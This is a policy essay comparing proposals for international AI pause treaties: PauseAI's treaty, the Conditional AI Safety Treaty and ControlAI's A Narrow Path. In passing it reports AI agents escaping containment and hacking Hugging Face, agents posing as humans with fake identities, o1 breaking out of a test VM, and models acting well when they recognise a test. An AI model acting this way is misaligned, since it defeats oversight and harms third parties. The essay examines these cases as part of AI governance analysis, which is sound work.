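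The organisers let entrants decide which states had to ratify, but required that the treaty not expire until it was "universally agreed" that large-scale research could safely and ethically resume. Taken literally, this would let any one state prolong the halt indefinitely. That might reassure a government afraid that its rival would declare the safety problem solved too soon, but it would give a government that wanted a temporary pause good reason not to join.

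### PauseAI's treaty and its revisions

PauseAI also wants a worldwide treaty, but it has changed its mind about how to get one. In the 9 October 2024 version of its proposal, it called for a treaty that "needs to be signed by all UN member states" and looked to the international AI safety summits to produce it. Taken literally, this requirement lets any one of the UN's 193 members block the treaty. If each were 99% likely to sign, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would sign would be only about 14%, though the real odds could be better because states influence one another.

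PauseAI may not have meant this literally. It asked for signatures, which would not by themselves oblige any state to halt, and did not specify how many ratifications would be enough. It may have been describing the eventual goal rather than a condition for starting. But if the negotiators set no rule on entry into force, then under the Vienna Convention's default the treaty would take effect only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound.

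Under PauseAI's proposal, new training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters, would need approval from an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train the strongest general systems only if they could guarantee safety. In October 2024 that category covered any model that had more than 10¹² parameters, was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or was likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The FLOP limit is ten times higher than Miotti and Wasil's, but the capability test would cover a small model that outperformed a larger one.

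PauseAI also wants governments to consider limiting improvements in AI chips and the publication of more efficient training methods. The limit on publication is a strong reason to want nearly every state in the treaty. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, but one researcher in a country outside the treaty can publish an algorithm that developers everywhere can use the same day.

An unofficial copy of PauseAI's site shows that by 4 February 2025 the group had dropped the sentence about all UN members from its proposal. Three summits had produced nothing legally binding, and PauseAI now described ordinary treaty-making as slow and prone to vetoes. It wanted a faster process that no single country could veto. It called the involvement of the United States and China "crucial" and still wanted "buy-in from all countries". It also defined its capability limit by a score of 86% on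 MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, instead of by comparison with GPT-4. The limit barely changed, because OpenAI had reported about that score for GPT-4.

PauseAI's proposed process would have no vetoes, but two countries are indispensable to the treaty, and either could make it ineffective by refusing to join. The Vienna Convention already allows an international conference to adopt a treaty's text by a two-thirds vote, so China could not necessarily prevent other governments from agreeing on the wording. But no vote can make China a party against its will. If a halt would fail without China, then China can stop it by not joining, whatever the rules of the conference. PauseAI's process could still prevent the other 191 members from blocking the treaty, which would be a real improvement.

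The next change to PauseAI's proposal gave states a reason to join. An outside project's notes from the site, taken on 19 April 2026, quote a provision that would let a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system. The coalition could also object to the system's instructions and the values instilled in it. The heading reserves these powers for signatory countries.

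This addresses a fear that a safety guarantee does not. The Chinese government might accept that an American superintelligence would stay under its makers' control, and for that very reason worry about what they would do with it. As a signatory with enough allies, China could block the system or insist on different instructions. A small state would gain influence over a technology it could never build. How useful this is depends on how many countries it takes to block a system. If a few were enough, each member would have strong protection, but the world might never agree to deploy anything. If the treaty required half the membership, a government with few allies would gain little.

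### Going first without expecting company

In both the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal, PauseAI writes that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", but that nobody can expect them to pause "for a long time" while others continue. In *Theory of Change*, which explains its strategy, PauseAI says it does not expect any single country or company to pause at all, because whoever builds a new AI first stands to gain so much money or power.

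The claims are compatible because one is about what countries ought to do and the other is a forecast of what they will do. Campaigners often demand things they think unlikely. The words "for a long time" also allow for a country pausing briefly by itself in the hope that others will follow.

Such a pause could be worthwhile. In the two-state example, with monthly payoffs and a prize of 2, a state that stops alone for three months gets 0 a month instead of 1, so it gives up 3 in total. If its rival then joins it in a two-year halt, the first state gets 3 a month instead of 1, a gain of 48. The first state comes out ahead if its example raises the chance of the joint halt by more than about 6 percentage points. This ignores any lasting harm from losing its lead. With a prize of 4, the rival does better by continuing to race, and the three-month pause achieves nothing unless a treaty with inspections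 and penalties follows. Anthropic's delay to its next model in 2026 was a small corporate example, and Google showed no sign of having followed in its releases that autumn.

PauseAI says countries should pause "right now" and stay paused until developers know how to build powerful AI safely and under democratic control, which it accepts may never happen. Yet it doubts that a country could sustain such an open-ended halt alone. A government could reconcile these positions by stopping for a fixed period, say three months, and announcing that it would continue only if named rivals joined by the end. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version of the proposal includes such a deadline, so the first country to pause would have to set its own.

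In its April 2026 wording, PauseAI writes "We do not expect" instead of the earlier "we cannot expect". The earlier phrase came close to excusing the countries PauseAI was urging to act, since it suggested that a long solo pause was too much to ask. The new phrase is a prediction, which is easier to reconcile with a demand that someone go first. A government considering going first would still need to know how long to wait for the others.

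## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: join now, halt when danger is found

PauseAI asks governments to stop now, while the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit based in the Netherlands, asks them to agree now to halt later if AI comes too close to escaping human control. Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, proposed this Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in November 2024. He worked out the terms with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin in a March 2025 paper.

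### From joining to halting

States would join the treaty before any danger is found. Barten wrote that the signatories should include "at least the U.S. and China", but neither his article nor the paper by Scholefield and colleagues makes this a requirement. Neither sets a number of ratifications or names a state that must ratify first, so "conditional" refers only to the danger that would trigger a halt.

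If negotiators did not fill that gap, the Vienna Convention's default of unanimous consent would apply. If the United States and China both took part in the negotiations, neither could be bound without the other, but any smaller country taking part could also hold up the treaty.

Each party to the treaty would regulate AI development above a compute threshold, in companies and government and ideally in the military too. Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes set the threshold. The proposals they reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so a government signing today would not know whether it was agreeing to audit a few companies or hundreds of university groups. Unlike the 2023 consortium plan, the treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

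Public institutes would test each model above the threshold during training. They would have "grey or white box access", meaning they could examine some or all of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could check the developer's information security and risk management.

The institutes would have to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. If they found that it did, member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

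An institute may be unable to show that a model is dangerous and still not be convinced that it is safe. The treaty would stop such a model if it required the institute to be convinced of safety, but not if it required the institute to show danger. With today's methods, many frontier models would probably be in this position, so the treaty might halt many models or almost none, depending on which test governments adopted.

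In Time, Barten would require a laboratory to show a regulator, before building more general AI, that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which he gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites an American goal for reactor core damage that is five times looser. If twenty models each ran at Barten's limit for fifty years, and their risks were independent, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 2%, which is high if the result could be human extinction. A developer could not prove the figure by experience, because it would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident. Nuclear engineers calculate such small risks from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

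### One model or all of them

The two texts also differ on how much AI development would stop. In the Time version, signatories would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to loss of control, which reads like a general halt. In the 2025 paper, a finding against a model would pause that model's development.

Suppose ten companies each build a dangerous model, one after another, and the institutes recognise such a model nine times in ten. Under a general halt, they need to catch only the first, so they have a 90% chance of stopping in time. If they must judge each model separately, their chance of catching all ten is about 35%, assuming their mistakes are independent. A model-by-model rule also stops the leader first, so its rivals could catch up until their own models failed the same test, and a rival with a more lenient institute could overtake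 it.

That would be a serious problem, because each institute might have to judge its own country's companies. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may get deep access, and the necessary security clearances, only for models developed in their own jurisdiction. The others would have to accept the results. The proposal includes no voting rule for the network and no procedure for a disagreement between, say, the American and Chinese institutes. A government that could pressure its own examiners could cheat without a hidden data centre, and inspectors counting chips would find nothing wrong.

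China's place in the network was uncertain from the start. In 2024, Barten listed it among the countries with safety institutes. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

### If-then commitments, from companies to states

Barten took the treaty's trigger from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments. Each company would name red-line capabilities in advance, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems or copy itself, and promise specific safety measures if it found one of them in its own models. Outsiders would scrutinise the commitments, which were meant to apply until governments finished their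 regulations.

The same authors wanted governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They thought this would be politically feasible despite disagreement about how fast AI was advancing, since people who expect slow progress also expect the strict rules not to take effect. Four of the 25 authors worked at Chinese universities, which may help Beijing see the idea as more than an American one.

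Barten also modeled the treaty on responsible scaling policies, which are companies' own plans for testing their AI models and taking precautions if they prove dangerous. In the podcast interview *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he said it was a little unclear what the companies had committed to. He also doubted that developers could judge their own work fairly, because they own shares in their companies and focus almost entirely on making their AI more capable.

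Under the treaty, states would therefore make the promise instead of companies, and public institutes would make the judgement instead of developers. The treaty would also be somewhat less precise. Bengio and colleagues wanted a named capability matched with a named measure, whereas Barten and his co-authors propose a pause in response to an "unacceptable risk", which they do not define.

### Why a sceptic might sign

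The treaty appeals mainly because states would give up little by joining today. Barten wrote that all current AI was far below the level at which humans might lose control, so the treaty would not restrict it, or narrow systems for tasks such as climate modelling. He said in the interview that he supports PauseAI's work but would find it hard to order a pause now, even with a king's power, because AI was probably not dangerous enough yet and the economic reasons to continue were strong.

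Barten sees no rational reason for sceptics to refuse the treaty. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". By Barten's argument, LeCun could support the treaty without changing his mind, because if he is right, the institutes will never find a danger that triggers a halt.

Barten also wants the treaty signed early because progress can be sudden. The transformer, a design introduced in 2017, made today's language models possible. He wrote that another breakthrough of that size might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, and that governments could not negotiate a treaty in that time. Signing early has another advantage, which he does not mention. A state that signs years ahead cannot be sure whether it or its rival will be ahead when the halt comes, so equal terms are easier to accept.

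Still, a sceptical government could refuse to join because it fears a false alarm. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will ever threaten human control and a 20% chance that overcautious institutes will declare such a threat when there is none. It would then consider a mistaken halt twenty times as likely as a justified one. Other burdens would begin at once, since companies would have to open their most valuable models to government testers, and cloud providers would have to report how much computing power their customers use. These burdens are small compared with a halt, but they may still seem serious to a company that fears spies.

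### When the finding comes too late

Missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". Developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it, and later improvements can give it abilities it lacked when tested. An advanced system might also behave well because it recognises a test. Researchers at MIRI cite this unpredictability in a wider argument for halting early.

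Scholefield and colleagues concede most of this. They call evaluation an immature science, in which a small change to the wording of a question can noticeably alter a model's score. The British institute, which they expect to help judge systems, had said that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

Barten's case for signing early makes the difficulty worse. If a breakthrough could produce human-level AI in a few months, an institute that tested every three months would learn of the jump six weeks late on average, and would still have to reach a verdict. He told his interviewers that a sudden jump would be quite dangerous and that he hoped progress would be gradual. He therefore partly agrees with advocates of an immediate pause, but they differ on how likely a jump is and how much economic growth is worth giving up to guard against one.

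The paper responds partly by calling for more evidence. Institutes could require a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies what might go wrong and shows that the risk stays within set limits. The paper also discusses researcher Luca Righetti's advice to work backwards from results that would persuade policymakers to act. His example is a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a bioweapon. A government would find a clear result hard to dismiss, but the trial could prove the danger only once a dangerous model existed.

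Barten's other reply is that someone has to decide how close is too close, and that public institutes are best placed to do it. When he posted the article on a discussion forum (*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, Otto, 2024), a reader complained that it promised "a solution" but left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten changed the title and answered that he wanted to outline a solution, and that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

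That is candid, but it doesn't answer the objection. Bengio and colleagues have a better answer, which is to stop well short of the danger. They write that decisions that depend on a model not crossing a red line "need large safety margins", and that better tests would allow smaller ones.

However, a margin of that kind would require governments to stop a profitable industry before anyone could show them a dangerous model. Suppose the institutes want the halt to begin when the best models reach a tenth of the effective compute they consider dangerous. If more efficient methods alone triple effective compute each year, the halt must begin about two years before the danger, and earlier still if companies keep buying more chips. The wider the margin, the closer the treaty comes to the immediate pause that Barten himself would hesitate to order. A narrow margin makes the treaty easy to sign,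 but the halt may come too late. I expect governments to choose a narrow one.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

An incident in July 2026 came close to the kind of case the treaty was written for. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They turned an internal software system into a message board and coordinated there without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July they used exposed credentials and security flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and download four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

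Under the treaty, the American institute would probably have been the judge, since OpenAI develops its models in the United States. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and the treaty would have covered such models better than existing practice does. The British institute's voluntary agreements give it access to models before deployment, but a company may keep a model for itself and never deploy it. Scholefield and colleagues would have institutes test models during development, whether or not a release was planned.

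OpenAI investigated itself. It told Shah (2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*) that it was working with external advisers under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee. METR published a separate report but had no power to halt anything. Revell (2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident.

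Agreeing on what should trigger a halt would have been harder than agreeing on who decides. The treaty is mainly meant to prevent humanity from losing control of AI, whereas OpenAI lost control only of its own agents, for several days. Opponents of a halt could have blamed the testing environment, which OpenAI had failed to isolate properly, and asked for a better one. They could also have quoted Matt Suiche, a security engineer who told Geo News, in *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), that agents built on older models could already carry out breaches of this sort.

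OpenAI took six days to notice the break-in, so it could hardly have shown that its yearly risk of losing control was below 0.002%. If it had carried the burden of proof, the institute should have paused at least the research model. If the institute had instead needed to prove that the risk was unacceptable, it would more likely have demanded better security and let training continue. A general halt across all member states seems unlikely under either test, because the damage was limited and OpenAI could point to a specific fault to repair. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI did take the research model offline, but the company chose to do so, and its decision did not oblige any rival to stop.

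China's participation would also have mattered immediately. If the United States had joined the treaty and China had not, an American finding would have stopped OpenAI while the developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 carried on. Geo News describes these two Chinese models as approaching the best American systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because leading American models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to process the data.

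The break-in happened during a test, which is a problem for a treaty that relies on testing. In early August, the British institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity evaluations. One created fake online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code on a live website. The attempts failed and the institute stopped them quickly, but it could not order either company to pause.

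Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in a statement from the centre that detecting an incident after the fact "will not be enough". The treaty's security audits would need to cover incidents like July's, in which the agents were trying to get out. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the audits mainly as protection against outsiders who might steal a model.

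### New names and weaker judges

The institutes have changed since Barten chose them. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team for criminal misuse. The institute's work still included loss of control. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle announced the change and said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control".

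The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name matches an order of 29 September in which President Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Lawyers drafting a ban on superintelligence would now have to make clear that the ban does not cover all AI.

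In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In June a House committee had advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

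Barten wanted public institutes because they would be independent of the companies, but they are not independent of governments, and under the treaty a government might have the most to lose from an honest finding. Some observers told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Such ties might also make the White House more likely to act on a warning. But if an institute that answered to the White House cleared an American model, Beijing would have little reason to believe it, and Washington would surely say the same of a Chinese institute.

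Britain's institute is better funded, but it depends on other countries' companies. In September 2026 it wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, admitted in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

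Narayan also promised in October to legislate where necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that his plans contained no new regulatory power and "no obligation on AI developers". Parliament would have to give someone the power to demand access to a model and to stop its training before Britain could carry out its part of the treaty.

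## A Narrow Path: a twenty-year halt and the institutions after it

Britain's institute cannot demand access to a model or stop its training. The campaign group ControlAI lists that power among the first things every government should create. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote the 2023 draft treaty on a compute cap. *A Narrow Path*, which he later wrote with three co-authors, includes similar limits in a longer plan. Phase 0, Safety, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep the halt in place despite rivalry between states. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure and predict what AI systems can do, then build transformative AI (powerful enough to change whole economies) that stays under human control.

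*A Narrow Path* puts the halt first, arguing that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end the human species. International institutions come second. It argues that competition would wear down any halt that lacks them. The paper calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed", but it also calls on countries to adopt the Phase 0 measures immediately, and a country that does so may be stopping alone.

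### Why twenty years

Miotti explained the choice of twenty years in October 2024, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years if nobody prevented it, so a twenty-year halt would outlast that range. But he valued the figure mostly because anyone planning for twenty years has to ask whether each measure would hold that long. He also thought that people who know how slowly governments build institutions would, if anything, find twenty years too short.

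The halt could last longer than twenty years. Miotti agreed with his interviewer, Gus Docker, that it should last until researchers can understand and control these systems, and that a definite number mainly gives people something to rally around. Phase 2 aims for powerful AI that remains a tool, not superintelligence. Both points make the halt harder to accept for a government that eventually wants superintelligence, but a known end date would give each rival a reason to prepare in secret for the race that followed.

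### What Phase 0 forbids

The plan has four safety conditions. AI systems must not improve other AI systems, must not be able to break out of their computing environment, must not be "unbounded", and must not reach superhuman general intelligence. Miotti's reason for the first two is that a system able to do either could escape any other limit placed on it.

The ban on AI improving AI applies to what A Narrow Path calls found systems, models that emerge from training rather than from hand-written code. Miotti's clearest example of a violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Nvidia could still use AI to design chips, and a developer could still use it to transcribe meetings. Courts would settle borderline cases. Miotti noted that companies were already using their models to speed up their engineers in 2024. By September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development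 of its successors, so the rule would now interrupt the daily work of the leading companies. A country that adopted it alone would immediately slow its own developers.

Miotti's example of breakout is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024. The testers gave it a broken hacking exercise. The model gained control of the virtual machine running the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It crossed one boundary but never left the server, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 crossed several, including the one between OpenAI's computers and another company's.

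An unbounded system is one whose developer can't say in advance what it will be unable to do. Miotti compares AI with bridges, whose engineers calculate the load before anyone drives across. A model that reads cancer scans clearly counts as bounded, because it takes in images, puts out text and can't run code. A general model might count as bounded for one danger at a time, for instance if its developer could show that it had learned no chemistry.

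Few if any of today's leading models would meet this condition, going by Miotti's description of them. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief written for any country, would forbid developing or deploying a system without a safety case showing that it won't use the dangerous capabilities. Miotti says developers are still discovering what their general models can do as much as a year after testing them. He also told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that most AI development could continue during the twenty years, and that AI might still automate most labour. Both can be true only if developers quickly learn to bound what general models can do, or if narrow models turn out to be enough. As under the 2023 draft treaty, a government might have to withdraw products its citizens already use.

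### Licences and breakout time

The fourth condition, the limit on general intelligence, relies largely on compute thresholds. Under ControlAI's brief, a developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would have banned all training above a tenth of that. A data centre or cloud provider would need a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the rated speed of about a hundred H100 chips, and would have to track its hardware and identify its customers. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third type of licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

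Miotti also wants a cap on the total computing power of each data centre. The cap is meant to create a breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a cheat would need to build a weapon after deciding to break the rules. For example, under the brief's two thresholds, a data centre just small enough to avoid a licence would need a little over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. If its owner smuggled in enough chips to make it a hundred times faster, it would need only 12 days. Inspectors would therefore have to look for arriving chips as well as forbidden training runs.

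Better algorithms shorten the breakout time even without smuggling. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after two years the small data centre could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁵-FLOP model in about four months. After ten years, halfway through the halt, a single H100 could do it in two days. The trend may well slow before then, especially if the halt discourages research, but a fixed compute limit would be nearly useless long before the twenty years were over.

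Miotti accepts that compute is only a proxy and proposes a second test, which would compare AI systems with people who do paid work remotely. A system that outperformed them would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute it had used. This would catch an efficient model that its developer submitted for testing, but not one trained in secret on a few chips, which might be the greater danger by the second decade of the halt.

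### What a country does before others join

A government can adopt Phase 0's regulator, licences and bans by itself, and ControlAI does not make them conditional on what other countries do. AI safety institutes would become independent regulators that could revoke licences, delete AI systems and seek criminal penalties. Phase 0 also includes a treaty through which states would hold one another to similar limits. No national regulator can close a laboratory abroad, so Phase 0 could prevent superintelligence for twenty years only if states adopted such a treaty or every country with a capable developer passed the same laws.

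ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for individual nations to "lead the way" first with laws at home, then build consensus and pressure for an international treaty. The group started with British lawmakers. In less than three months, more than 20 of them, over a third of those it had briefed, publicly supported its campaign.

The United States would give up far more by acting first than a country without a frontier developer would. A ban on superintelligence requires no sacrifice until somebody is close to building it, but a ban on AI improving AI would hold a leading country back every day. A cautious government could pass the first ban on its own and delay the second until its rival adopts it too. ControlAI recommends both at once and does not make this distinction in its brief.

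When Miotti explains why dangerous AI must not spread, he imagines a country that has adopted limits, sees others rushing ahead and asks, "Why am I limiting myself?" His answer is the institutions proposed for Phase 1. Until they exist, the countries that moved first have to keep their limits out of conviction, or because their rivals are too far behind to matter.

### The institutions of Phase 1

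Two new bodies would support the halt. The first, the International AI Safety Commission, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would monitor stocks of computing hardware, check that each country had a licensing system and enforced the safety conditions, and help countries monitor one another. Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity. Later, the chips might check whether a training run had a valid licence. Miotti said in 2024 that such chips were still prototypes, and he did not want governments to wait for them.

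The IAEA is a less reassuring model for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The agency's full inspections apply to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. As recognised nuclear powers, the United States and China choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI commission that copied this arrangement would inspect most closely the countries least able to build superintelligence. It could reassure the United States and China only if both accepted a kind of inspection that neither accepts for its own weapons.

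Miotti offers the Biological Weapons Convention as another precedent, and admits that states have sometimes broken it. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining, and the convention had no inspectors to find it. The lack of inspectors supports his case for a commission with real powers, but the Soviet programme also shows that a major state may sign a ban and immediately start to cheat.

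The second body is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint laboratory based on an idea from Miotti's 2023 work with Hausenloy. It could do more advanced research than private companies, and the signatories would share the results it had proved safe.

Docker asked what a country like Nigeria would gain by joining. Miotti answered that it would be safer from extinction and would receive GUARD's discoveries, which might help with scientific problems and automate some work. Docker doubted that Nigeria would get them, since the most useful discoveries can also be the most dangerous. Miotti largely conceded the point. A system that was very good at biology could help someone design a new pathogen even if it never escaped human control, so GUARD might share some results only with the governments of participating countries and withhold others entirely. A government weighing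 membership should therefore allow for the chance that it won't receive some discoveries, especially the most useful ones.

Much would depend on who decides that a result is safe to share. If the United States could block a release, China would be trusting its rival to hand over the gains from a joint halt, and a Chinese veto would trouble Washington just as much. *A Narrow Path*, in its published summary, does not cover voting shares or the number of ratifications needed to start the treaty.

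Speaking about how the system would begin, Miotti said he expects that "some countries get together and decide to implement this", then monitor and sanction those that don't follow. On this account, no particular country has to join before the system can start. He is wary of going beyond sanctions, because forcing a nuclear power to stop could mean nuclear war, and he wants governments to try cooperation first. Yudkowsky accepted that risk and wanted states to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, but Miotti regards the risk as the main reason to negotiate.

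GUARD would make a joint halt more valuable and sanctions would make racing alone less valuable, as the benefits and export controls of the 2023 consortium would. In the two-state example with a prize of 4, joining becomes the better choice once the combined effect of GUARD and sanctions is worth more than 1. During Phase 0, though, GUARD has nothing to share, and a small group of early members may have little power to punish anyone.

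### How the plan might fare in China

In June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research held a red-teaming sprint in which participants looked for ways the plan could fail. A reviewer credited one entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), with pointing out that Phase 0 gives states too little incentive to join its treaty. Another participant used past Chinese regulation of finance, energy, pollution and technology companies to study how Phase 0 would work under one-party government in China, and challenged the plan at four levels, from the regulator up to the national leadership.

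A Narrow Path calls for a regulator independent enough of politics to stop training runs, dismiss teams and even dissolve companies. Chinese regulators, however, answer to the Communist Party. In 2020, the authorities halted the share listing of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder Jack Ma had publicly criticised financial regulation. The participant saw this as an agency following political orders. The case also suggests that China's leaders could stop a powerful AI company overnight if they wanted to. A regulator's independence would matter more if the leaders signed the treaty and then changed their minds, because the regulator would have to resist them, and no agency in Beijing could be expected to do that.

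The plan has a similar problem in the United States because of the closer ties between the White House and its AI testing center. The study suggested that a treaty should ask China for competent and transparent regulators instead of independent ones, and cited civil nuclear power, where Chinese agencies work alongside IAEA inspectors. That is more realistic, but a rival would then have to rely much more on foreign inspection.

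Local officials may be harder to control than the central regulator. Beijing rewards them for growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company in their region. Under the air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A treaty could bring in outside observers with less confrontation by offering local authorities equipment and training. China's leaders might intend to comply and still break the treaty, a danger that the study raises here but the two-state example leaves out. Washington would have trouble telling such a breach apart from deliberate cheating.

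The third challenge was companies evading the rules. In the study's scenario, a Chinese laboratory trained several models below the compute threshold, then merged them into a far more capable one, while its internal review board certified that all was well. The technical part is doubtful, because merging small models that were trained separately doesn't reliably produce a much stronger one. Developers can split one large model across many machines, but the whole training run still counts towards the threshold. A company would be more likely to cheat by lying about its chips. The objection that internal review boards are weak is still fair, and the study proposed using the Party committees inside technology companies to enforce the rules.

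The participant expected the last difficulty to be the biggest. China struggles to make the most advanced chips in quantity, so it has reason to keep a treaty that preserves its access to foreign ones. As its own industry improves, it will have less to lose by breaking the treaty. It might even sign with the intention of leaving once it could supply itself. *A Narrow Path* does not address the danger of defection until Phase 1, which the study argued is too late. The study recommended sanctions from the start, along with rewards such as advanced chips with built-in safeguards, a role in GUARD and use of the best models that had passed safety tests.

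Rewarding China with chips could keep it dependent on foreign suppliers, which would make defection harder, but it would also give China more of the hardware it would need to defect. Whether the reward would discourage defection overall depends on whether the safeguards on the chips would still work if China's government tried to remove them.

The participant was reasoning from other industries, so none of this tested the plan against actual Chinese AI policy. The participant also thought that the United States and the leading AI companies might currently be the larger obstacle. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave feedback on drafts of the study, but the published version does not record whether they accepted its criticisms. Miotti's interview from the year before partly answers these criticisms, since he already wanted both rewards for joining and sanctions for defecting,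 but it does not address the delay before either becomes available.

### The call for a ban in 2026

Miotti set out ControlAI's current position in a June 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion. He calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence. He wants the United States to ban it at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere, and work with other countries on an agreement with verification. Each party would ensure that nobody on its territory built superintelligence. If an outsider tried to build it, the parties could respond with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between their intelligence services.

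He thinks enforcement is possible because advanced AI needs a large and visible industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to print them, and Nvidia designs most of them. Data centres can use as much power as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

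But he also warns that this advantage may not last, because within a few years better algorithms and chips could make the resources needed for superintelligence too small for anyone to monitor. This is a good argument for acting soon, but it is also a serious problem for a prohibition that has to last until somebody solves the control problem. Early in the ban, the parties would lose their best means of detecting cheating. They would then have to restrict research and better chips as well, or accept much more intrusive surveillance. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2024 that he wanted to avoid such surveillance by stopping dangerous AI from spreading in the first place.

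Miotti points out that nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, as evidence that states can cooperate in a tense period. That record covers only the use of nuclear weapons. Ten countries have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, and several did so after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. If a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, as Miotti expects, building one would itself be the disaster, so a ban would fail if even one country built one.

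The terms for rival states are unchanged since 2024 in one important respect. The United States would act first, willing countries would follow, and all of them would stay bound even if China refused. Miotti says it is in no country's interest for anyone, including that country, to build superintelligence. If every government believed this, going first would carry little risk. The sanctions he proposes are meant for governments that don't believe it.

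The inducements have changed more. Miotti's essay does not mention GUARD, shared discoveries or a twenty-year term, and relies on the common danger and on penalties for outsiders. He may have left them out only because it is a short article for American readers, and ControlAI has not announced that it has dropped the earlier offer. Without that offer, though, sanctions in the example with a prize of 4 would have to be worth more than 1 by themselves. Recent American policy would also make an offer to share the results less believable to a government in Beijing that was asked to give up its own programme in return. According to the essay, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and the company had to disable both.

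## The 2025 draft agreements against premature superintelligence

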